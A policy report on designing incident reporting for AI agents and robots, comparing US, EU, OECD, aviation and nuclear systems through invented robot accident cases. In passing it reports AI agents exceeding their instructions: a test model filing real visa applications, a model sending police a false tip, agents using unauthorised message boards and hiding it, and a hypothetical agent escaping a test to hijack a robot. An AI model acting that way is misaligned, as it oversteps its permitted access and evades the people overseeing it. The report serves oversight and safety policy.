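MLex (2026), reporting on a summit in Singapore, describes China as mainly interested in deploying robots on a large scale and Japan as more focused on standards and safety. One Japanese project aims to collect 100,000 hours of robot data to help developers train models. Accident statistics also require data on hours of use.

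Ordinary workplace records already include some robot accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

### A pan of hot water

In an invented case, a family's humanoid robot helps with the cooking. On the night of 3 June 2027, the manufacturer installs a new model for gripping objects. The next evening, the robot lifts a pan of hot water off the cooker and drops it. The water scalds a visiting grandmother, who spends two nights in hospital.

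If this happens in the United States, the CPSC is the authority most likely to find out. The manufacturer may hear from the family or notice the fall in the robot's data. It must judge whether it has evidence of a defect, and the CPSC's rules generally allow up to ten working days to investigate. If the manufacturer blames a greasy handle rather than a defect, it may never report the accident. The family could report it, but they may not know that the CPSC accepts reports from the public. The agency also collects records from a sample of hospital emergency departments, but staff might describe the injury as a scald from a pan of water without mentioning the robot.

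OSHA would learn of the accident only if the injured person was at work. If the victim was a carer from a home-care agency, the agency would have to report the hospital admission within 24 hours. If the family employed the carer directly, OSHA's rules wouldn't apply. The FDA would normally expect a report only if the manufacturer sold the robot as a medical device, for example to help people with disabilities.

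If the accident happens in France, the manufacturer must notify the French authorities through the EU's portal once it knows that the robot caused a serious injury. Two nights in hospital would probably qualify. The notification has to identify the product and describe the circumstances as far as the company knows them. It doesn't have to name the version of the grip model or mention the update. An AI incident report would not be due, because those rules start more than a year after the accident.

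In June 2029, a second report might be due, either under the machinery rules or directly under Article 73. That would depend on whether the robot counted as machinery or a household appliance, and whether an outside body had to assess its grip model.

In both countries, an official might therefore read that a robot dropped a pan without learning that its software had changed the night before. The update is an obvious possible cause, but a worn finger joint or an unusually heavy pan could also explain the drop. Investigators could inspect the joint. They could also have the same robot lift the same pan with the old and new models, but they would think of this test only if they knew about the update.

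Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in injury reports. If the robot can change after it is sold, the form should also ask when it was last updated. A family may not know the date, but the manufacturer can look it up in minutes.

### How many robots are there?

The manufacturer could also check whether its other robots had started dropping pans more often, but it would need to know how many pans they lift. Suppose they dropped two in 400,000 lifts before the update and nine in 100,000 lifts after it. The rate would have risen from 0.5 to 9 per 100,000 lifts, which would point strongly to the new model, even if only one of the 11 drops hurt anybody. A regulator that received only the accident report could not calculate this.

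Most robot injury studies lack data on how many robots were in use and how many hours people spent near them. In Ohio, robot-related claims fell by 51% over 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, especially if companies were installing more robots, but the researchers had neither figure. They also couldn't calculate claims per worker, because they lacked reliable staff numbers for some employers.

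In the Korean figures, manufacturers had 96% of the accidents and used about 89% of industrial robots, so they had roughly three times as many accidents per robot as other businesses. But a factory robot may run day and night while one in a shop runs for two hours a day, so the risk per hour could be lower in the factory.

Alemzadeh and colleagues could calculate rates for surgery because only one company had FDA approval for that kind of robot, and it told investors how many operations surgeons performed with it. For some years, the researchers had to get this number by measuring the bars on graphs in the company's presentations. Makers of internet-connected home robots could provide much better figures because their machines can count hours and tasks automatically, but the accident-reporting rules in the US and the EU don't require companies to report them.

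## Who should report, and to whom?

The maker of a household robot knows when its software changed, but may never hear that the robot scalded someone. In general, the model developer knows the model, the application developer knows the tools and permissions, the deployer knows the setting, and the victim knows the harm.

In an invented case, an American warehouse uses wheeled robots to move crates. The robot maker built them around a vision model that a model supplier runs on its own servers. The model examines camera images and tells the robot whether the way ahead is clear. One Monday morning, a robot takes a corner at full speed and hits a worker, who breaks an ankle and spends the night in hospital. Each party knows something useful:

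- **The model supplier** released a new version on Friday. Another customer has since complained that it misses people standing behind plastic film.
- **The robot maker** wrote software that skips the usual slowdown at corners if the model reports a clear path.
- **The warehouse operator** stacked film-wrapped pallets at that corner on Saturday. On Sunday, a robot nearly hit a cleaner there.
- **The worker** noticed that the robot's warning beep hadn't sounded for a week.

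### Three ways to divide the duty

The law could make one company responsible for reporting, as Article 73 of the EU AI Act does with the provider. Here that would be the robot maker. A regulator would know whom to fine for a missing report, but the robot maker can only report what it knows or can get others to tell it.

A second rule would require every company to report what it knows and let the worker report too. Experience in aviation suggests that this overlap is useful. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that US reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added details to another 7%. But a regulator would have to recognise that four reports describe one accident. The model supplier may also have nothing to report at first, because the accident looks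 like any other request to check an image from its servers' records.

Under a third rule, the companies' contracts would require the operator to report accidents to the robot maker, and the robot maker to report them to the model supplier. This is cheap, and the companies already know whom to call. But the worker has signed none of these contracts, a small robot maker can't dictate terms to a large model supplier, and there may be no contract if the model is open-weight.

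| Fact | Robot maker reports alone | Everyone reports | Contracts pass facts along |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses people behind film | Only if the supplier admits it | Yes, once the supplier hears of the accident | Yes, unless a confidentiality clause protects the other customer's complaint |
| A "clear" signal cancels the slowdown | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone must also tell the regulator |
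| A near miss on Sunday | Only if the operator mentions it | Yes, if the duty covers near misses | Yes, if the contract covers near misses |
| The silent warning beep | Perhaps, from the robot's records | Yes, if the worker reports | Perhaps, from the robot's records |

A combination would probably work best. The deployer would send a short alert, since it usually learns of an accident first. The company that connected the model to its tools or robot body would then lead the reporting, and the other companies would have a few days to give it specified facts, such as the model version and any similar complaints. A supplier that didn't want to reveal another customer's complaint to a business partner could send it straight to the regulator. A deployer that had assembled its own agent from an open-weight model would have to both send the alert and lead the reporting.

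US officials have not settled this division. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

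Deciding who reports is only one part of the design. Wei and Heim identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ.

| Dimension | Options | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Correct the fault, or penalise someone for it |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, government bodies | Whether the worker can report, and to which office |
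| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, but also security if someone had hacked the robot |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | The model's blind spot, the film at the corner, Sunday's scare, Monday's injury |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether the operator must report Sunday's near miss |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether the employer learns who complained about the beep |
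| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warn other warehouses, publish the case, inspect the site or order changes |

Nine case studies suggest that mandatory reporting works best for severe harm. By one estimate, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Such duties may also change behaviour. After US states required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%.

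Loopholes can make reporting requirements much less effective. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

Rules that require reports only of severe harm miss most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Voluntary systems can collect these milder cases. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, has NASA run the system because NASA has no power over them. NASA also removes identifying details from the reports.

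A copy of this system for American railways, also run by NASA, did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. So a trusted recipient isn't enough if companies see no benefit in joining.

Wei and Heim are unsure whether the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions also help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

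Confidentiality matters most for individuals, who may fear for their jobs. Mandatory systems for companies are usually open or confidential rather than anonymous, which makes sense because a regulator may need to ask the company more questions. For AI, this suggests that companies should report serious incidents under their own names, and that employees should have a confidential channel. A test engineer who saw agents reach the internet could use that channel even if a manager thought the event trivial.

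### Safe harbours and accountability

In aviation, the regulator generally can't use reports to NASA in enforcement. Such protection seems to matter. In one survey of health workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for a lawsuit, though this figure reflects stated intentions rather than actual reporting.

The most useful report is often the most incriminating. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid account may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details would help prevent another accident, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

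Lawmakers could keep the operator's report out of court without protecting the facts behind it. The injured worker's lawyer could still demand the robot's logs and the pallet records. The operator would deserve protection from a fine if it had reported Sunday's near miss that evening, but the case for leniency would be much weaker if it mentioned the near miss only after Monday's injury.

A safe harbour also gives a company little reason to report if it is unlikely to be punished anyway. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for their agents' break-ins. GovAI's proposed safe harbours might therefore attract few reports until lawmakers create penalties for failing to report.

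### Which office should receive the report?

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator, such as OSHA | Knows warehouses and can order changes | May not notice the same model failing in a hospital |
| AI authority | Can compare failures across industries | Knows less about each workplace |
| Cybersecurity agency | Is used to urgent reports of intrusions | Has little reason to handle a robot that simply failed to see someone |
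| Single entry point | Gives the reporter one address | Still has to send each report to the right office |

Regulators can punish companies and require repairs, but they sometimes have a reason not to look for incidents, because a rising count may reflect badly on them. Agencies without these powers tend to be trusted more.

Cybersecurity reporting in the United States shows the problem with adding recipients one at a time. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, from 22 agencies. Utilities still struggle with these requirements, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's account of a recent panel held by Congress's audit office. One incident can require reports to several agencies, each with its own definition and deadline.

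AI would add more deadlines. Suppose instead that the robot hit the worker because an AI developer's agent had escaped from a test, broken into the warehouse's network and taken over the robot.

| Report | What starts the clock | When the report is due |
|---|---|---|
| Operator to OSHA | The worker enters hospital on Monday at 10:00 | Tuesday at 10:00 |
| Operator to the federal cybersecurity agency, under a planned rule | The operator discovers the break-in on Tuesday at 15:00 | Friday at 15:00 |
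| Operator to investors, if it is a listed company | It decides on Thursday that the incident is material | The following Wednesday |
| Developer to California, if the state's law covers it | It discovers two weeks later that its agent was responsible | 15 days after that |

The planned rule comes from a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, so it would apply to the warehouse only if it counted as critical infrastructure, perhaps because it supplied hospitals. Companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The reports would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form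 While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). This may be difficult because even similar businesses have different deadlines. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) notes that banks have 36 hours to report a cyber incident to their federal regulator, while credit unions have 72.

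*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers can harmonise reports only by tying them to their public purposes. In the warehouse case, OSHA may need to inspect the corner before anyone moves the pallets, while investors need to know whether the company has lost a lot of money. Those purposes justify different deadlines, but not making the operator describe the same accident on three forms. A single entry point could collect the shared facts once, give the accident a number and forward each agency's questions to the operator.

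### What the US government planned in autumn 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord on advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is only "morally binding", according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), although federal legislation could follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

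Anthropic disclosed in October that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

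At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for such reports. Hoefer expects the process to cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as well as models that exceed their instructions. But there is no general federal duty to report, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. A defence official may be well placed to protect secrets, but it is less clear that his process would alert a warehouse or a small software company whose systems an agent had entered.

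On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published the third and most detailed plan, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These range from limiting an agent's access before an incident to coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public after one. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the plan the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance so far on securing the isolated environments where developers test models.

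The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The definition can include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical machinery, and a separate definition covers near misses. This is much wider than the state laws and would cover the visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face.

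This definition still leaves out a lot. The agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so the toner agent's gift cards would not primarily be a control incident. The original warehouse accident probably wouldn't be one either, because the robot was doing its assigned job and failed to see a person. If federal officials based mandatory reporting on this definition alone, they would miss many of the accidents most likely to injure someone.

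The agencies also want developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the roughly two-month delay. A deadline that started at detection would have covered only the last few days of that delay. If the police had suspected that an AI was responsible, they could have reported the tip through such a channel, which could have shortened the rest.

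### Australia's missing address

OpenAI emailed a general inbox about the Medicare breach. A simple remedy is for governments to publish one staffed address for urgent AI incidents, so that a foreign developer doesn't have to work out which department runs a particular website.

The proposal in Independent Australia, which is an opinion article and not government policy, would then divide the work sensibly. The health authorities could deal with the Medicare portal, and the AI Safety Institute could investigate whether OpenAI's agents had entered other systems in the same way. The institute would need to receive every report, though, including those a sector regulator considered minor.

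### Who should investigate?

OpenAI's invitation to METR and Redwood Research gave outsiders unusually good access. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received agents' unedited reasoning. METR considers this an excellent precedent, and the public would know far less about the attack without it. But OpenAI set limits that an official investigator should not have to accept:

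- **Time.** OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises. It invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six.
- **Period.** OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, about matters such as which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. The agreement excluded such matters as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the damage.
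- **Access.** The investigators could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the prototype, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could state whether anything important was missing.

These limits narrow what the findings cover without making them wrong. The report explains in detail how the agents behaved, but it explains much less about why nobody stopped them. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI should resume testing would need the second explanation at least as much as the first.

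Writing for CSET, Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. They model it partly on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The board can't regulate or fine anyone, and it lets outside experts and companies take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to co-operate, partly because participants get access to information about the accident.

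In the warehouse case, such an agency could compare the model supplier's complaint, the robot maker's software and the operator's pallet records. No single company has all three, and each has a reason to emphasise somebody else's mistake. Dixon and Frase would also require developers to design their systems to support investigations, and suggest exploring an equivalent of a flight recorder, which could save a snapshot of the model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. This would help here because the supplier might replace the faulty version within days.

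The main practical difficulty is expertise, because a public agency would need people who could earn a lot more at an AI company. It would also need its own budget for computing, whereas METR's team relied on free credits and higher usage limits from OpenAI. The agency could start small, investigating a few serious cases a year and hiring groups such as METR to help. Its important advantage over METR would be a legal right to choose its questions, demand records and publish its conclusions.

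### Why companies want secrecy

Companies have several reasons to keep such investigations confidential. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. Dixon and Frase expect companies to resist automatic recorders unless lawmakers address concerns about proprietary data and security. Companies may also worry that sharing information with competitors could raise problems under competition law.

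These are good reasons to let investigators see more than the public does, but weaker reasons for not telling people about a danger that affects them. Wei and Heim describe how product manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to avoid disclosing defects.

Withholding details until there is a fix works for ordinary software flaws, but less well for AI models, because developers may not know how to remove an unwanted behaviour. If the vision model kept missing people behind plastic film, waiting for a complete fix could leave other warehouses uninformed for months, even though they could avoid the problem in the meantime by moving their pallets.

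## How could international frameworks be extended to agents and robots?

A warning about plastic film would help every warehouse that uses the same vision model, including those abroad, where American regulators have no authority. The OECD already has two tools for sharing such information across borders, the Hiroshima framework and the common format for incident reports. Neither includes a question about robots or would show how often an agent goes wrong.

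### Four ways to extend them

The OECD could add a few questions about robots to the Hiroshima form, next to its question about agentic systems. This would be quick, but every organisation would have to read questions that most could not answer. Each revision of the form also makes it harder to compare one year's reports with the next.

Bogen and colleagues recommend a stable core based on the Hiroshima principles, plus modules that are easier to update. A bank without robots could skip a robot module, and the OECD could rewrite that module without changing the core. They also suggest that organisations might update their reports after a major change, such as a serious incident or a large increase in capability, instead of on a rigid schedule. That would suit a robot maker whose software changes every month, although the company would have to judge which changes were major.

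Adding optional fields to the incident form would help with single events. The most useful fields would record whether AI was moving a machine, which tools an agent used, how much autonomy it had at the time, and when its software last changed. Perset and colleagues designed the format so that countries could adapt it to their own laws, so a government could add these fields without waiting for the OECD.

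Governments could also leave robots to the authorities that already handle cars, medical devices and consumer products, and link those authorities' databases. If each record gave the model version, an analyst could see that a robot that dropped a pan in Lyon used the same gripping software as one that dropped a tray in an Ohio hospital. The databases would not need identical categories. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several ways of classifying incidents can coexist because they answer different questions, but that conflicting definitions cause friction because definitions determine who must report.

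These options work best together. Modules can collect yearly totals, the incident form can describe single events, and sector authorities can investigate. A government that wants to start smaller could begin with AI security incidents, as McGregor (2026) suggests in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. That would cover an agent that breaks into a server, but not accidents such as a robot dropping a pan.

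### What the modules could ask

The two draft modules below are the author's own, not an OECD proposal. The example answers cover one year and come from two invented companies, one that sells a purchasing agent and one that makes wheeled robots.

**Draft module for agents**

| Question | Example answer | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do without asking a person? | Spend up to €80 per order and €400 a day, and email suppliers | A tester can attempt a forbidden payment |
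| Who can stop it, and how quickly? | The user can stop one agent at once. The company can stop all of them within a minute. | A user can test the first control. The second needs a drill with a witness. |
| How many tasks did it perform? | 2.4 million purchases | Payment providers' totals, if they share them |
| How many incidents were there, and how many people did they affect? | 36 incidents of unauthorised payment, affecting 310 customers | Complaints and disputed payments give a minimum |
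| How many incidents were there per 100,000 tasks? | 1.5 | The arithmetic, but the result is only as good as the two counts |
| Who noticed the incidents first? | The company noticed 14. Customers and shops noticed 22. | Dated complaints |

The OECD would have to define a "task" for each type of agent. If this company made 25 tool calls per purchase and counted each call as a task, its rate would fall from 1.5 to 0.06 per 100,000 without any improvement in safety. The OECD would also have to define an incident and decide whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Asking for the number of people affected makes that choice matter less.

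The last question is meant to detect weak monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a company says its software detected every incident first, it may have no good way for customers to complain.

**Draft module for robots**

| Question | Example answer | What an outsider could check |
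|---|---|---|
| How many units are in service, and where? | 900 in warehouses and 300 in shops | Sales and customs records |
| How many hours did they operate? | 1.8 million, including 600,000 near people | Logs from a sample of robots, compared with customers' shift records |
| How many people did they injure? | 3 seriously and 24 slightly | Reports to safety authorities, mainly for the serious injuries |
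| How often did a remote worker step in? | 5,400 times, including 90 to prevent a collision | Very little without the company's logs |
| Which updates changed how the robots move? | Two, in February and September, both on every unit | Customers can read the version number on their own robots |
| What does a robot do if it loses its connection? | It stops within two metres and sounds an alarm | A laboratory can test this |

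These robots seriously injured 1.7 people per million hours of operation, or five per million hours spent near people. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who works in the shops. The form should collect the counts and hours as well as the rates, because a small manufacturer might truthfully report a rate of zero based on few hours of operation. If its robots had worked for only 40,000 hours, the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars would give an upper bound of 75 serious injuries per million hours.

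Figures on remote interventions need the most careful interpretation, because a decrease could mean that the robots had improved or that the company had fewer people watching them.

At present, the OECD would not assess the substance of these answers. Under the terms in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. But the OECD may ask for non-public supporting information, and it may delist an organisation whose answers prove inaccurate. It could use those powers to request sample logs from a few companies each year, though it would need more staff and a different policy on verification.

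### How aviation shares accident reports

International aviation has had such a system for decades. Its rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, oversees them. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, sets out the main steps:

1. The country where an accident happens notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured. It also notifies ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg or is a turbojet.
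2. Those countries may send representatives to join the investigation.
3. The investigators send out preliminary information within 30 days.
4. They publish a final report, if possible within 12 months. If they need longer, they publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.
5. They send ICAO a version of the findings in standard codes.

Annex 13's definition of an accident is easy to apply. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, it covers a death or serious injury, damage that needs repair, and a missing aircraft. Nobody has to establish the cause before reporting. The explainer adds that the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Annex 13 also has an appendix on protecting investigation records.

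The standard codes make the reports searchable. *Annex 13 Reporting Obligations* (Mistos, 2024) describes an ICAO database with more than 42,000 records going back to 1970. The first notice opens a record, and later reports update it. The OECD's incident monitor, by contrast, is likely to list late findings as a separate event.

Governments have the duty to report, so an aircraft manufacturer can't opt out. If the country where the accident happened does not investigate, the other countries involved can ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead if they get no reply within 30 days.

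Even so, only 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 had a completed report, according to a review cited in *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. IATA suggests that accidents have become so rare that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate them. ICAO has since seen an improvement, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports*. If more than a third of reports are missing when a treaty calls for them, an even larger share will probably be missing under a voluntary AI scheme.

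### How countries share nuclear reports

Wei and Heim list the nuclear industry as another with both national and international reporting. International reporting goes through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and separates urgent warnings from lessons.

The rule on warnings followed the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, when a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet Union had announced anything. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send significant radiation into another country, the government responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where. Each government must also name a contact point that is available at all hours. Australia had no such contact point for AI when OpenAI emailed a general inbox.

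To share lessons, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a database of events at nuclear power stations. Only authorised users in the participating countries can read the full reports, which makes it easier to be candid about mistakes.

The industry also has a common seven-level severity scale. An event can reach Level 3 without hurting anyone if a power station comes close to an accident and has no safety measures left. A similar scale for AI could give a fairly high rating to an agent that escaped from a test and reached the internet, even if it did no damage there.

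| What the systems rely on | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI agents and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | One definition of an accident, and shared codes | A common severity scale, which includes near misses | The OECD, the EU and California use different definitions |
| A duty on governments | Yes | Yes, for accidents that may affect other countries | No |
| Identifiable equipment | Registration marks and serial numbers | Licensed power stations at fixed sites | Usually serial numbers for robots, but often nothing for agents |
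| Protected reports | Rules on investigation records | Restricted access to the database of lessons | No international protection |

Robots are closer to meeting these conditions than agents. An injury caused by a robot happens in one place, and the robot is still there afterwards. Governments could probably agree on an accident notice for robots well before one for agents.

### Chinese robots and the membership rule

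To file a Hiroshima report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, a group of governments that works with the OECD), or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

China is not an OECD member, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* does not include it among GPAI's 46 member countries. According to Agence Europe, China did not sign the Recommendation in 2019. Companies based in China therefore appear to be ineligible.

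This would leave a large gap in any module on humanoids. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports worldwide shipments of about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, so manufacturers outside China shipped fewer than 600. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the total. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that China exported robots of all kinds to 148 countries and regions in the first quarter.

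Thirteen countries in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process, are also outside the eligibility rule. They include Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Three others, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, may qualify through the EU. Bogen and colleagues would admit them all. That seems an easy improvement, but it would not help with Chinese robots, because China was not on the group's list of members in May 2025.

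Joining GPAI would be difficult for China, because the existing members decide by consensus. Adhering to the Recommendation might be easier, since China has already endorsed the G20's AI principles, which the OECD describes as drawn from its own.

Until then, the OECD could collect data from organisations that use Chinese robots. A Spanish hospital or a Canadian warehouse is eligible to report. It knows how many hours its robots worked and whom they hurt, but not how many robots the manufacturer has sold or what happened to the manufacturer's other customers.

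A better solution would be to let any manufacturer use the robot module without being listed as a participant in the Hiroshima process. Some governments would object that they can't check a Chinese company's figures. But the OECD doesn't verify anyone's figures now, and importing countries could compare the reported number of units with their customs records. The nuclear database is a useful precedent, because China takes part even though an OECD agency helps to run it.

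### Small firms and secrets

According to the OECD, the pilot of version 2.0 took about three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily a company could find the information. A short module might add an hour for a company that already counts its agent's tasks, but other companies would first have to build a way to count them.

Small firms also have trouble seeing what their suppliers do. Bogen and colleagues suggest a separate, lighter version of the form for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD doesn't have to lower its expectations for everyone else. *HAIP Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2026) includes a worksheet that organisations can fill in from their existing documents. The modules could let a company answer "our supplier has this information" if it names the supplier.

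Secrecy is harder because the OECD publishes Hiroshima reports in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential data. Publishing total hours and injuries poses little danger, but exact permissions are riskier. A thief who read that an agent asks for approval only for payments above €80 would keep every theft below that amount. The public version should therefore give a range, such as "under €500", and a regulator should have access to the exact limit.

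Detailed incident reports belong in a separate system. TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way* reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a standard way to document and share agent incidents. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's commentary on the scheme, recommends keeping its reports confidential and publishing the lessons. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. International bodies could help design the categories and distribute anonymised lessons without reading the confidential reports.

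That is a sensible division, although the coalition includes companies that sell AI and security products. Governments would still need their own access to serious cases.

### When an agent crosses borders in seconds

Suppose a Spanish travel company uses an agent that a Canadian firm built on an American model. The agent runs on a server in Ireland. After a faulty update, it cancels hotel bookings in nine countries in 40 seconds. The table applies aviation rules to this case.

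| Country's role in aviation | Nearest equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|
| Where the accident happened | The nine countries with cancelled bookings, and perhaps Ireland |
| Where the aircraft is registered | None |
| Where the operator is based | Spain |
| Where the designer is based | Canada for the agent, and the United States for the model |
| Where the manufacturer is based | Canada |

In aviation, the country where the accident happened normally sends the first notice and leads the investigation. In this case there are nine or ten such countries, and each may see only a few unhappy guests. As a fallback, Annex 13 requires the country of registry or the operator's country to notify the others of a serious incident when the country where it happened doesn't know about it. For agents, notice from the operator's country should be the normal rule. Spain would open one record, and the other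 countries would add to it.

A notice could protect the Canadian firm's other customers, who may install the same update that evening, though it could not arrive in time to save the first bookings. To warn those customers, the notice needs to include only the agent's version, what the agent did and whether it is still running. The notice should go to contact points that are available at all hours, as in the nuclear convention.

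The problem is milder for robots. If a robot injures someone in Norway while a remote worker in another country is steering it, the police at least know to start investigating in Norway.

### What governments and the UN propose

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), which by then had 66 member countries and regions, adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March. The plan consists of voluntary projects, mostly workshops, training and information sharing. Singapore will lead a session on the risks of agentic AI and collect real examples for its own framework. Volunteers will also study how the Hiroshima process fits with other rules, which could reduce duplicate reporting. No project deals with robots or incident reports.

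Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party goes further. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) proposes that Japan lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models and how to contain them if they become a threat. It argues that the Hiroshima process would be more effective if countries jointly built systems for risk assessment and technical audits. It also calls for closer co-operation on standards for agentic and physical AI.

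The white paper is a party document, but in July the government adopted a related plan, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). In it, the government promises to expand the Hiroshima process and lead the development of international standards for autonomous driving. The plan also assigns Japan's AI Safety Institute to collect and share incident information from around the world. That would be a natural starting point for linked databases, though the plan does not set out a common form.

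Ministers from GPAI countries have also listed a wider scope for the Hiroshima framework among their priorities, according to the OECD. CAIDP, an American policy group, went further in 2025 and appealed to G7 leaders to turn the voluntary principles into enforceable law, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process*.

The UN's most concrete proposal is still the draft regulation on automated driving, which covers only vehicles. The UN's two new general bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, are not responsible for collecting incident reports. A CircleID commentator argues that both need the kind of evidence such reports would provide.

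### Should the OECD wait?

There is a good case for waiting. The OECD has not yet published its full analysis of the version 2.0 reports, and governments still disagree about what an agent is. Early categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on AI methods from before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". If the OECD replaced such categories every two years, nobody could follow a trend.

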